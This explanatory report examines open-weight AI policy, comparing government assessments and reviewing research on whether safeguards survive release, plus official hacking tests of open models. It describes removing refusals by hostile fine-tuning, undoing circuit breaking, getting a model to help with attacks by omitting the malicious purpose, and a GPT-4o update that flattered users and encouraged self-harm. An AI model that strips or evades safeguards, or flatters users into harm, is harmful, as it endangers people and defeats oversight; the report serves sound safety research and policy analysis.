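The NTIA considered restricting the release of model weights, monitoring the risks while building the ability to respond, or accepting or promoting openness. Restrictions would hold back safety research and achieve little if other countries kept publishing, and some commenters argued that they would violate the constitutional right to free speech. Under a hands-off policy, the government would learn too little about emerging dangers.

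The NTIA recommended monitoring. Officials would encourage audits, or require them where the law allowed. They would also monitor the leading closed models, because open models tend to acquire the same abilities months or years later, and would measure that delay, which the NTIA called the "policymaking runway". A restriction works best before the ability appears in an open model, so the length of the runway determines how quickly officials have to act. They would set thresholds for each risk in advance and consider a response if one was crossed.

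An appendix sketches how this might work for a weapon. Officials would track who could build it with a model's help, from someone with a specialised doctorate to an average adult, and where that person could get the materials. If only people with doctorates could build it, and suppliers had to track purchases, the government would do nothing. If a master's degree was enough and suppliers faced no legal restrictions, it would consider restricting either the weights of that class of model or the materials. The grid is only an illustration, but it shows that a government can sometimes reduce the danger from a model by restricting materials instead of the model.

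The NTIA (2024) described these recommendations as "embracing openness" when it announced them, but it had concluded only that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It also admitted that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond to them effectively, although the recommended policy depended on that capacity.

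### Personal data inside published models

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, paid more attention to the people whose information goes into a model. For *Open source practices in artificial intelligence*, published in July 2024, its staff reviewed research, licences and earlier official studies to identify good practice. They knew the law well but relied on other people's experiments, and the CNIL labelled their proposals as work in progress.

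The staff distinguished three levels of openness by what outsiders can learn about bias:

- With the weights alone, outsiders can use the model and check for bias in specific cases.
- With the training data as well, they can audit the dataset and see whether it is representative.
- With good documentation of how the developer built the dataset, they can also look for bias in the way people collected, labelled and prepared the data.

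Most open-weight models reach only the first level. Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold the data, which may contain personal information or copyrighted work. The CNIL's staff suggested substitutes, such as artificial data based on the original, a statistical description, or a representative sample with personal information removed.

The weights can also reveal personal information. The staff cited a 2015 experiment by Fredrikson and colleagues, which showed that an attacker may be able to reconstruct a face that a facial recognition model was trained on. A language model may reveal someone's details even in ordinary use. A company can filter a closed model's answers, but users of an open model can remove the filter. When someone objects to the use of their data, the developer may have to retrain the model and then persuade everyone with a copy to replace it.

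If a model gives out a woman's home address and she complains, the developer might publish a corrected version within a month, but every saved copy of the old one will still contain her address. The CNIL's staff proposed licence terms that require users to act on such complaints, and a channel for announcing updates. A hospital or a bank would probably comply with these terms, but a stalker would not. The staff were also unsure how far the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would apply to volunteers and hobbyists, because it exempts purely personal activities.

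The assessments did find that openness has advantages for accountability. Victims of a faulty system may find it easier to prove the fault if experts can examine the model. Regulators would also benefit, because the AI Act gives them deeper access to a closed system only when the developer's documents are not enough for an audit.

But the staff doubted that volunteers could always find a model's flaws before those flaws spread to new models built on it. In 2023 a Stanford team released Alpaca, an adaptation of Meta's Llama, two weeks after Llama itself, and a Berkeley team released another, Vicuna, a week later.

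The CNIL's staff recommended that developers publish code, documentation and, where lawful, training data along with the weights. Developers could also test whether a model repeats personal information, and ask people who download it for their contact details. Another proposal would require businesses that use an open model to show that it meets a certain level of legal compliance. This would give developers a commercial reason to improve their models, because cautious customers would avoid those that fell short. The staff questioned whether it was wise to publish a few models, such as one that its creators said could infer sexual orientation from a photograph. They still saw some value in letting other scientists test that claim, provided someone kept track of who had the model.

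### The competition case for open weights

The most favorable assessment came from staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law. In July 2024 they posted a statement, *On Open-Weights Foundation Models*, on the agency's technology blog. Based on the history of open-source software, they expected open weights to bring similar gains, including more innovation and lower costs. The AI Alliance, which campaigns for open AI, quoted their conclusion that such models could "generally benefit the public". The staff also acknowledged the risk of "spam, scams, and other harmful uses", a passage quoted by Jung in *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting*.

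The agency's chair, Lina Khan, explained the reasoning to start-up founders that month (*Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, 2024). She pointed out that a small company that builds on open weights can spend its money on products instead of training, and runs less risk that the owner of a closed model will suddenly raise the price of access.

Khan had three reservations. A company may publish its models to attract developers, then close later versions once those developers depend on it. She compared this to Facebook, which let outsiders build apps on its platform and later cut off those that challenged it. A licence may also stop people from using a model to compete with the company that made it. And criminals were already using AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of people without their consent.

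This argument relies largely on the comparison with software. Khan gave no figures for the effect of open weights on prices or market shares, and could hardly have done so in 2024, when she was describing a market in its "early days". The NTIA's doubts about who controls the computing power suggest that start-ups may gain more in the market for products than in the one for models.

Jung, a lawyer at the advocacy group TechFreedom, saw no need for a new agency to license open models, which a Californian bill then proposed. He concluded from the staff's statement that the FTC can already pursue people who use AI to deceive or harm consumers. His argument is weaker for anonymous fraudsters abroad than for companies based in the US.

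The FTC staff statement disappeared from the agency's website in September 2025, according to Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also encouraged open weights, so the removal did not mean the government had turned against them. But a staff statement does not bind an agency, and new leaders can delete it.

### Open models inside the German government

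A ministry that uses AI may worry most about depending on a foreign supplier. Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues (2025), of the Berlin research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, asked in *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung* whether the German federal administration had become critically dependent on outside suppliers of language models. They drew on existing market studies, a review of policies in Germany and abroad, a survey of federal AI projects, and interviews with people who work on those projects. Germany's digital ministry hosts the study on its website.

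The criteria for each project were whether the administration could switch to another model, shape the system to its needs and influence its suppliers. The risks turned out to be manageable. Most of the models run on the government's own hardware, and staff can replace them with low to moderate effort or choose among several that are good enough. No outside company is essential to keep the large shared systems running. The projects also only assist officials, so a breakdown would not stop the administration from functioning.

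However, most of these models come from outside Europe. Wachsmann and colleagues call them open source, while noting that the meaning of the term is changing. The German government can keep using the models it has downloaded, but it still depends on others to publish better ones. Wachsmann and colleagues therefore recommend that Germany consider developing its own openly available model, based on European norms and values.

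The study covers only part of the government's dependence on AI suppliers. It leaves out tools that officials use without approval and the cloud infrastructure the models run on. The researchers asked what openness does for a government as a customer, so their favourable answer has little bearing on what criminals might do with the same models.

Project staff said that the legal rules on AI were too complicated and that the uncertainty made them less willing to share their systems with other public bodies. Berlin can therefore lose some of the benefits of open models even when the weights are free.

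According to the CNIL, a commission set up by the French prime minister recommended supporting open AI internationally and having independent bodies inspect and evaluate it. The CNIL's staff also drew on a 2021 study of open-source software and hardware for the European Commission. It linked openness to higher economic output but warned that the stimulus to innovation might be limited to new start-ups. The study predates the current generation of language models, so its figures are a weak guide to how open weights will affect growth.

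### Reports for many governments at once

The OECD's August 2025 primer was meant to inform governments about openness without prescribing a policy. The OECD used an experimental database of commercially available models and their benchmark scores, and found that the average performance of open-weight models had improved rapidly since early 2024. The data cover what companies offer for sale, so they do not capture what people do with copies on their own machines.

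Like the NTIA, the OECD warned that attackers can study a published model to find weaknesses in others. It regarded misuse in biology and chemistry as possible but uncertain, because the evidence was limited. It supported judging releases by their marginal risk, but only as part of a wider assessment. It reasoned that repeated comparisons can lead governments to accept more and more harm, which it called the "boiling frog" effect. It added that countries may reasonably differ about how much risk a release adds.

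For its 2026 presidency of the G7, a group of rich democracies, France asked the OECD for a paper on the economic and strategic benefits of openness, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. The resulting paper, *Benefits of AI openness*, therefore deals with benefits. A G7 statement then cited it for the view that open-weight models and related software can help the economy. The dangers are covered in the OECD's 2025 primer.

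The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advisers from more than thirty countries, has a broader mandate. It sets the value of open-weight models for research and for people with few resources against the risks that a release cannot be reversed, safeguards can be removed, and misuse is hard to trace. The report gives countries a common account of the evidence but leaves policy to governments, including whether to allow a particular release.

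### Where the assessments agree and why they differ

| Assessment | Who produced it | Main concern | Position on openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2024 | Agency staff, on the President's orders | Security, rights and competition | No restrictions yet; monitor the risks and prepare to act |
| CNIL, 2024 | Agency staff | Personal data and people's rights over it | Favourable, if developers publish more than weights and protect personal data |
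| FTC staff, 2024 | Agency staff | Competition and consumer protection | Favourable, with a warning about scams |
| OECD, 2025 | Intergovernmental body | Choices facing policymakers in many countries | No single policy; assess added risk as part of a wider strategy |
| Wachsmann and colleagues, 2025 | Outside researchers | The government's dependence on suppliers | Favourable; consider a German or European open model |
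| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | International panel of scientists | Evidence about risks | No policy recommendation |

The NTIA, the CNIL and the OECD agree that openness is a matter of degree and that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. The NTIA and the CNIL also agree that outsiders need more than the weights to examine a model thoroughly. The NTIA and the OECD both said they had too little evidence for a firm conclusion about the gravest danger, help with biological or chemical weapons.

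Their differences have more to do with their duties than with the facts, and all four could be right about the same model. If a company trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters on patients' letters and published the weights free of charge, the model would have been too small for the NTIA's inquiry. FTC staff might have welcomed it as a cheap starting point for new medical products, and a German ministry could run it without depending on a foreign service. The CNIL would want to know whether it repeats patients' names, and might expect the developer to retrain it.

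A government that relied on only one of these assessments would miss problems that another agency had found. The United States could follow all of the NTIA's advice and still have no way to remove a person's address from old copies of a model. A single agency's aims can also conflict, as when the CNIL wanted developers to publish training data to expose bias but withhold it to protect privacy.

Who carries out an assessment also matters. Agency staff know their powers and can act on what they learn, but they tend to look for the problems that their law covers. Outside researchers can collect facts that an agency does not have, as the Fraunhofer team did with its survey, but they have no power to act on the results. Intergovernmental bodies can compare countries, but their members want different things and so find it harder to agree on specific recommendations.

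### The 2024 conclusions two years later

The NTIA's plan lost its political backing within six months, when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office in January 2025. Some of the monitoring happened anyway. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which succeeded the government institute that the NTIA had expected to do much of the testing, has examined individual open-weight models from China. It is much less clear whether any agency has set the thresholds that were supposed to prompt a decision. Özcan and colleagues, who reviewed policy in the United States, the EU, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when developers should release advanced models openly.

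Policymakers now have little time to respond before open models match closed ones. Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model is 93 days behind the leading closed ones. The NTIA took about five months from its request for comments to its final report. If an agency began a similar inquiry when a closed model first showed a dangerous ability, an open model might well catch up before the inquiry finished. The estimate concerns general ability, and a particular skill may spread faster or more slowly, but officials who want to act in time will have to agree on their response beforehand.

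Some of the missing evidence has since appeared, and it weakens the NTIA's most reassuring finding. In July 2024 the agency wrote that no model gave weapon makers more help than the internet did. The following year Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make such weapons. Under the NTIA's scheme, such a warning about a leading closed model is a signal to prepare for similar open models. The warning is not proof that Opus 4 would help an attacker succeed, and it leaves open how much publishing similar weights would add. Even so, the 2024 finding is no longer a reliable basis for judging a new release.

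The NTIA's description of the market is even more out of date. It described many American open models as more advanced than most closed models from other countries. The agency worried that rival armies would use American weights and hoped that the rest of the world would build on American models. Mozilla's count of OpenRouter traffic showed that Chinese developers now build most of the heavily used open-weight models. An American ban on publishing weights would not stop those developers, which strengthens the NTIA's case against the United States acting alone. Chinese developers' lead also makes monitoring harder, because the US government can demand audits from American companies but not from Chinese ones.

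Khan's warning about licences has proved more accurate. Under the Kimi K3 licence, companies above a revenue limit need Moonshot's agreement before they sell direct access to the model. For now this restricts established cloud companies and leaves smaller start-ups free to compete, but a successful start-up could soon reach the limit.

The CNIL's call to release more than model weights has had less effect, as Mozilla's review of open releases showed. For most open-weight models, a regulator who suspects that the training data caused a bias still has to ask the developer for the data.

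## Whether built-in safeguards survive the release of weights

The case for publishing a capable model is much stronger if its safeguards keep working after people download it. The three main safeguards are putting filters around the service, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Users of an open-weight model can switch off the filters and train away the refusals. Restoring the missing knowledge is harder, but leaving it out has drawbacks and does not work for every danger.

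### Filters stay behind with the service

A company that sells access to a closed model usually runs other software alongside it. One filter may screen each request before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before the user sees it. The company can also verify its customers' identities, but neither the filters nor the identity checks are part of the weights.

Developers can also publish filters. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have all released companion models that screen requests and answers. A well-meaning business or institution, such as a school that builds a homework assistant on an open model, may want to use one to protect its users. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model can easily disable such tools. The filters therefore don't stop someone who runs the model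 to commit fraud.

### Further training removes refusals

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in its weights, so people who download the model get it too. Developers usually add this tendency late in training, by rewarding the model for declining such requests. This changes what the model tends to do much more than what it knows. Earlier research by Jain and colleagues described fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over the model's underlying abilities. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison has still learned the chemistry, and further training can get it to answer.

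Removing a model's built-in safeguards after its weights are released takes little time or money. Casper and colleagues found that hostile fine-tuning undoes ordinary safety training within dozens of steps, each step being one small update to the weights. Developers of training methods designed to resist tampering often report good results, but when other researchers attacked these methods, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A business that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data can also weaken the model's refusals by accident.

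### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss without its refusals

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals and wanted to know how dangerous it would then be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of a hypothetical attacker who had technical expertise, good equipment and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

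Researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared them with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

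In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3. It also scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The training did little to improve hacking, partly because the original gpt-oss had never refused those tasks. Every version scored below o3 on the hacking competitions. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints.

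According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

The safeguards failed this test, as OpenAI had expected. The company released the model because it did not seem dangerous enough to withhold even without them. A developer cannot use that argument for a model that would be dangerous without its refusals. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

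The test also has weaknesses as an estimate of the worst case. OpenAI's own staff ran it on a model that the company hoped to release. They had fairly little specialised training data, used simple tools, and did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, though they admit that doing so might have made the model more capable. They also did not give rival open models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models. Attackers can now train the same gpt-oss weights, released in August 2025, with newer methods and better data than the test used.

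### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it, which should take more work than removing a refusal. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the British government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the same design but different training data.

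The filter had two stages. A keyword search flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious biological terms, and a small language model then classified each flagged document as a concern or not. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

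To measure the effect, the team used multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

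They then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed, training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless text from Wikipedia did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative safeguard that trains a model to scramble its own processing of dangerous topics.

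#### Where filtering fails

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the biology questions. Circuit breaking blocked this, so combining it with filtering worked better than using either method alone. But every defence failed when the researchers combined further training with supplied text.

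O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right document may not need much help from a model. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that reads and combines hundreds of papers could still save an attacker a lot of work. Casper and colleagues knew of no study that directly tested, with large models and realistic tasks, whether a model that lacks the relevant knowledge but has a search tool is as useful as one that already has the knowledge.

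Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. It worked for precise scientific facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents. It has worked much less well against toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests. In some experiments, models that had seen more toxic text were harder to trick than models that had seen less. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is less effective here because a model needs no specialised knowledge to be abusive.

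The main drawback of filtering is that the model loses useful knowledge. A strict filter removes many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones, and a vaccine researcher may want some of the same information as a weapon maker. Mistakes are also expensive to fix, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter let too much through, and may then have to start again.

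OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that partial filtering achieves little. The company reused filters from an earlier model and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After they removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well on biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, since a model can learn a lot from half of a large dataset. Size may also matter, because gpt-oss is about seventeen times as large as the models in that study, and a larger model may need more thorough filtering. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

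### Moonshot's attempt to reduce hacking skills

Moonshot tried filtering against a different danger in October 2026. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced this to security material mixed into the general data for mid-training, a stage between the original training and the final adjustments, and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The company removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

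It then measured the difference. Its in-house test asks a model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
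| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3 did. The unfiltered version scored about 57 percentage points higher than K3, and filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain.

Moonshot defends the release by comparing it with what people can already use. Without the filtering, K3.1 Pro would have outscored DeepSeek's model on this test. Moonshot says the released version also trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that open access helps defenders, such as people who check old software that rarely gets a security review. This argument is about marginal risk and relies on a test that Moonshot designed and ran itself.

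The figures also don't show how long the reduction will last. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, so it filtered the data only in the later stages of training, whereas *Deep Ignorance* filtered it from the start. An attacker might therefore restore the missing skill with fairly little training, especially since the model is still an excellent programmer. Hacking is also hard to filter out because repairing a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. Casper and colleagues list such closely linked skills among the unsolved problems.

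### Do closed models keep their safeguards any better?

Supporters of openness can object that users also get round the safeguards of closed models. O'Brien and colleagues accept that filters on requests are unlikely to stop every attack. In the biology part of OpenAI's own test, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what someone might get by tricking the public version or by splitting a forbidden question into innocent ones.

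The usual reply is that the developer of a closed model can notice such attacks and respond. Casper and colleagues give an example from April 2025, when outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face.

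This power is more useful against some kinds of misuse than others. If a single answer is enough to cause harm, closing the user's account the next day is too late. Someone who needs weeks of help gives the developer many more chances to notice, though fewer if they spread their questions over several accounts or companies. The power also depends on the developer monitoring its users. Tse and colleagues would judge a closed model as its developer intends to run it, which may give too much credit to a company that monitors carelessly.

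### Problems that researchers have not solved

Casper and colleagues describe sixteen open technical problems, from choosing training data to tracking models after release. Their review has the same two lead authors as *Deep Ignorance*, so their interest in data filtering is unsurprising, but they also report the disappointing result from gpt-oss.

Nobody knows how well filtering training data works across many languages, or how thorough it must be for the largest models. A model might also work out a dangerous skill from individually harmless documents. Some researchers have instead tried teaching models false information about dangerous subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues added inaccurate biology texts to the training data, the models often scored higher on questions about those subjects. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models more familiar with biology in general, which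 helped the models guess.

Testing of these safeguards is also weak. Most studies attack a model by fine-tuning it, but compressing a model or merging it with another can also damage its safeguards. There is no standard set of attacks, so a developer can choose attacks that its model will withstand. Hosts such as Hugging Face also have thousands of altered models to check, and even one thorough test takes a lot of computing.

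Other proposals would let developers keep some control temporarily. A developer could run part of a model on its own computers and let users run the rest, then publish everything once it has seen how people use the model. This makes the model slower, and researchers do not know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part. Simpler kinds of staged release already work. For example, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) dates from the days between the model's launch and the publication of its weights.

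After weights are released, investigators may want to know which model a criminal used and where it came from. Developers can hide an identifying watermark in a model, but ordinary changes such as fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also compare two sets of weights to see whether one descends from the other, though doing so for every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

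Developers have published little about their efforts. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned removing unsafe training data, often in a few sentences. Only OpenAI reported testing its model against tampering, and none described tamper-resistant training or a staged release. Some developers may have done more than they documented. Moonshot's figures for K3.1 Pro, with and without the security material, are more informative than most of what Casper and colleagues found.

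### What test would settle the matter?

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who warned Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same applies to safeguards. One cheap, successful attack proves that a safeguard does not last, but a safeguard that withstands one attacker may still fail against another.

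Testers can still produce a result worth acting on if they specify in advance which attackers the safeguard is meant to stop. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, knowledge of the field, money and time. The attackers in the two main studies had very different budgets. The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

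A more decisive test would give OpenAI's imagined attacker a model whose training data had been filtered as thoroughly as in *Deep Ignorance*. The developer would train two large models that differed only in whether their training data was filtered. The unfiltered model would have to be capable enough to be dangerous, or the comparison would reveal little. An independent team would then try to raise the filtered model to the other's level. The team could alter it in any way and give it search tools, and would measure success on realistic tasks instead of multiple-choice questions.

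If the team succeeded for a few thousand dollars, regulators should treat the model as if it had no safeguard. If it spent a seven-figure budget and the filtered model still fell well short of the danger threshold, regulators could reasonably rely on the filter against attackers with similar means. They would have to repeat the test as attack methods improved.

The most likely result may be in between, with the team succeeding only after it assembles an expensive set of specialised training data. O'Brien and colleagues think that such data could be the main obstacle for an attacker. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That would deter most criminals, but only one group needs to pay it and share the result. Regulators therefore have to consider how much the best-funded attacker would be willing to spend.

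## How much open models add to dangerous capabilities in the world

Users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so the danger of a release depends mainly on what the model can do and whether criminals could already get the same help elsewhere. Government testers have measured open models' hacking abilities in some detail. There is much less evidence on how much a release adds to what criminals can already do, although investigators have now recovered records of real attacks that involved open-weight models.

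### The capability gap as warning time

The capability gap is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Testers measure it by giving both kinds of model the same tasks, finding a leading closed model that did about as well as a new open one, and counting the months between their release dates.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models on 70 short tasks and in longer exercises on simulated networks. The easiest short tasks suited someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest called for more than ten years in the field. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. In the longer exercises,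 it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

The size of the gap depends on the skill. Raschka estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in general ability, but it trailed by about four and a half months in AISI's later hacking tests.

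AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Security teams that can use the leading closed models have a few months to find and repair flaws before anyone can download a model with similar skills. But not every defender has that access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using its Mythos models (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Under such an order, a bank in Seoul can expect a downloadable model with similar skills but can't use the closed model to prepare for it.

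The danger from open models can also grow while their gap with closed models stays the same. Suppose the best closed models can finish a two-hour hacking task in January and an eight-hour one in July, and open models stay six months behind. In July, anyone can download a model that finishes the two-hour task, and by the following January, one that finishes the eight-hour task.

In tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, the open model DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, scored 26.7% on CVE-Bench, which measures attacks on known software flaws. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model released that November, scored 50.5%. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat those jumps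 on the same schedule.

### Government tests of three open models

#### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reached much the same conclusion as AISI. It rated the model level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking skills, and level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall abilities. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of a set of difficult security puzzles, compared with 66% for Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5.

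CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and turned off the filters around the American models to measure their full capabilities. In a separate test of safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose. It never refused when CAISI asked it to build working attacks step by step without mentioning a malicious purpose. Someone who wants help with hacking may therefore only need to avoid saying what it is for.

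#### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. On ExploitBench, each task gives a model a flawed version of V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model has to turn the flaw into the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Models get partial credit for steps such as crashing the program. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, which is what an attacker most wants, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

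The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours to break into and steal from. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed explained that step 17 is less than halfway through the work, because the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge.

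K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in three of ten runs that spring, and GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). K3's first success came about three months after Mythos Preview's, but the gap in reliability was longer, since the best closed models were by then succeeding in six or seven of ten attempts.

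The Decoder suggested that K3 may be weak at building attacks because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, which would include few examples of advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block them. This is a guess about K3's training. If it is right, filters on closed models can also slow open models' progress in hacking, though the delay was short in this case.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) appeared on 8 December. AISI had built three harder networks and compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June. The two did about equally well on all three. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the details:

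| Simulated network | Starting point | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: small company with antivirus software and basic protections | Inside the network | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: the same kind of network with updated machines | Outside, with one vulnerable website | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: well secured, with no known way in | Not stated | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

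The small differences in the table mean little, because two models that both had a true success rate of 25% would get different scores on ten attempts about 80% of the time. K3.1 Pro can evidently still attack a small company network despite Moonshot's partial filtering of security material, though AISI did not test how well it builds attacks on individual software flaws.

Each successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost about the same, an attacker with K3.1 Pro's success rate on the first network would spend roughly $140 for each success. This estimate assumes the attacker can keep trying, but a real company that noticed a failed attempt might block later ones. The tests are least realistic in this respect, because the networks had no staff or software watching for intruders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The first two networks also had a route to the target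 built in on purpose.

AISI ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it to everyone. K3.1 Pro refused nothing. This compares ability fairly but can mislead readers about marginal risk, because Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and blocks dangerous requests. For a criminal who could not get past those controls, K3.1 Pro may be a large improvement on anything available before, even though it only equals a model from June.

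Two newer closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into Zero Energy in every run they completed. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, an open model could do the same in the first half of 2027. Martin reports a similar forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

The test results came too late to give defenders much warning. Preliminary results for K3 came out four days before its weights, and those for K3.1 Pro came out about a month after its weights, when attackers could already download the model. Defenders who want earlier notice have to follow tests of closed models.

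### Biological weapons and sexual images

The hacking figures are not a reliable guide to biology. AISI warns against extending its estimate to other skills, and CAISI's results suggest that the gap varies between fields. GLM-5.2 was far behind in hacking but scored 91% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, where Mythos Preview scored 93%. Both scores are so close to full marks that real differences may not show. On harder science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Mythos Preview 83%.

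CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI recorded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. A confident but wrong answer about growing a virus would therefore count as compliance, even though it might hinder someone trying to make a weapon.

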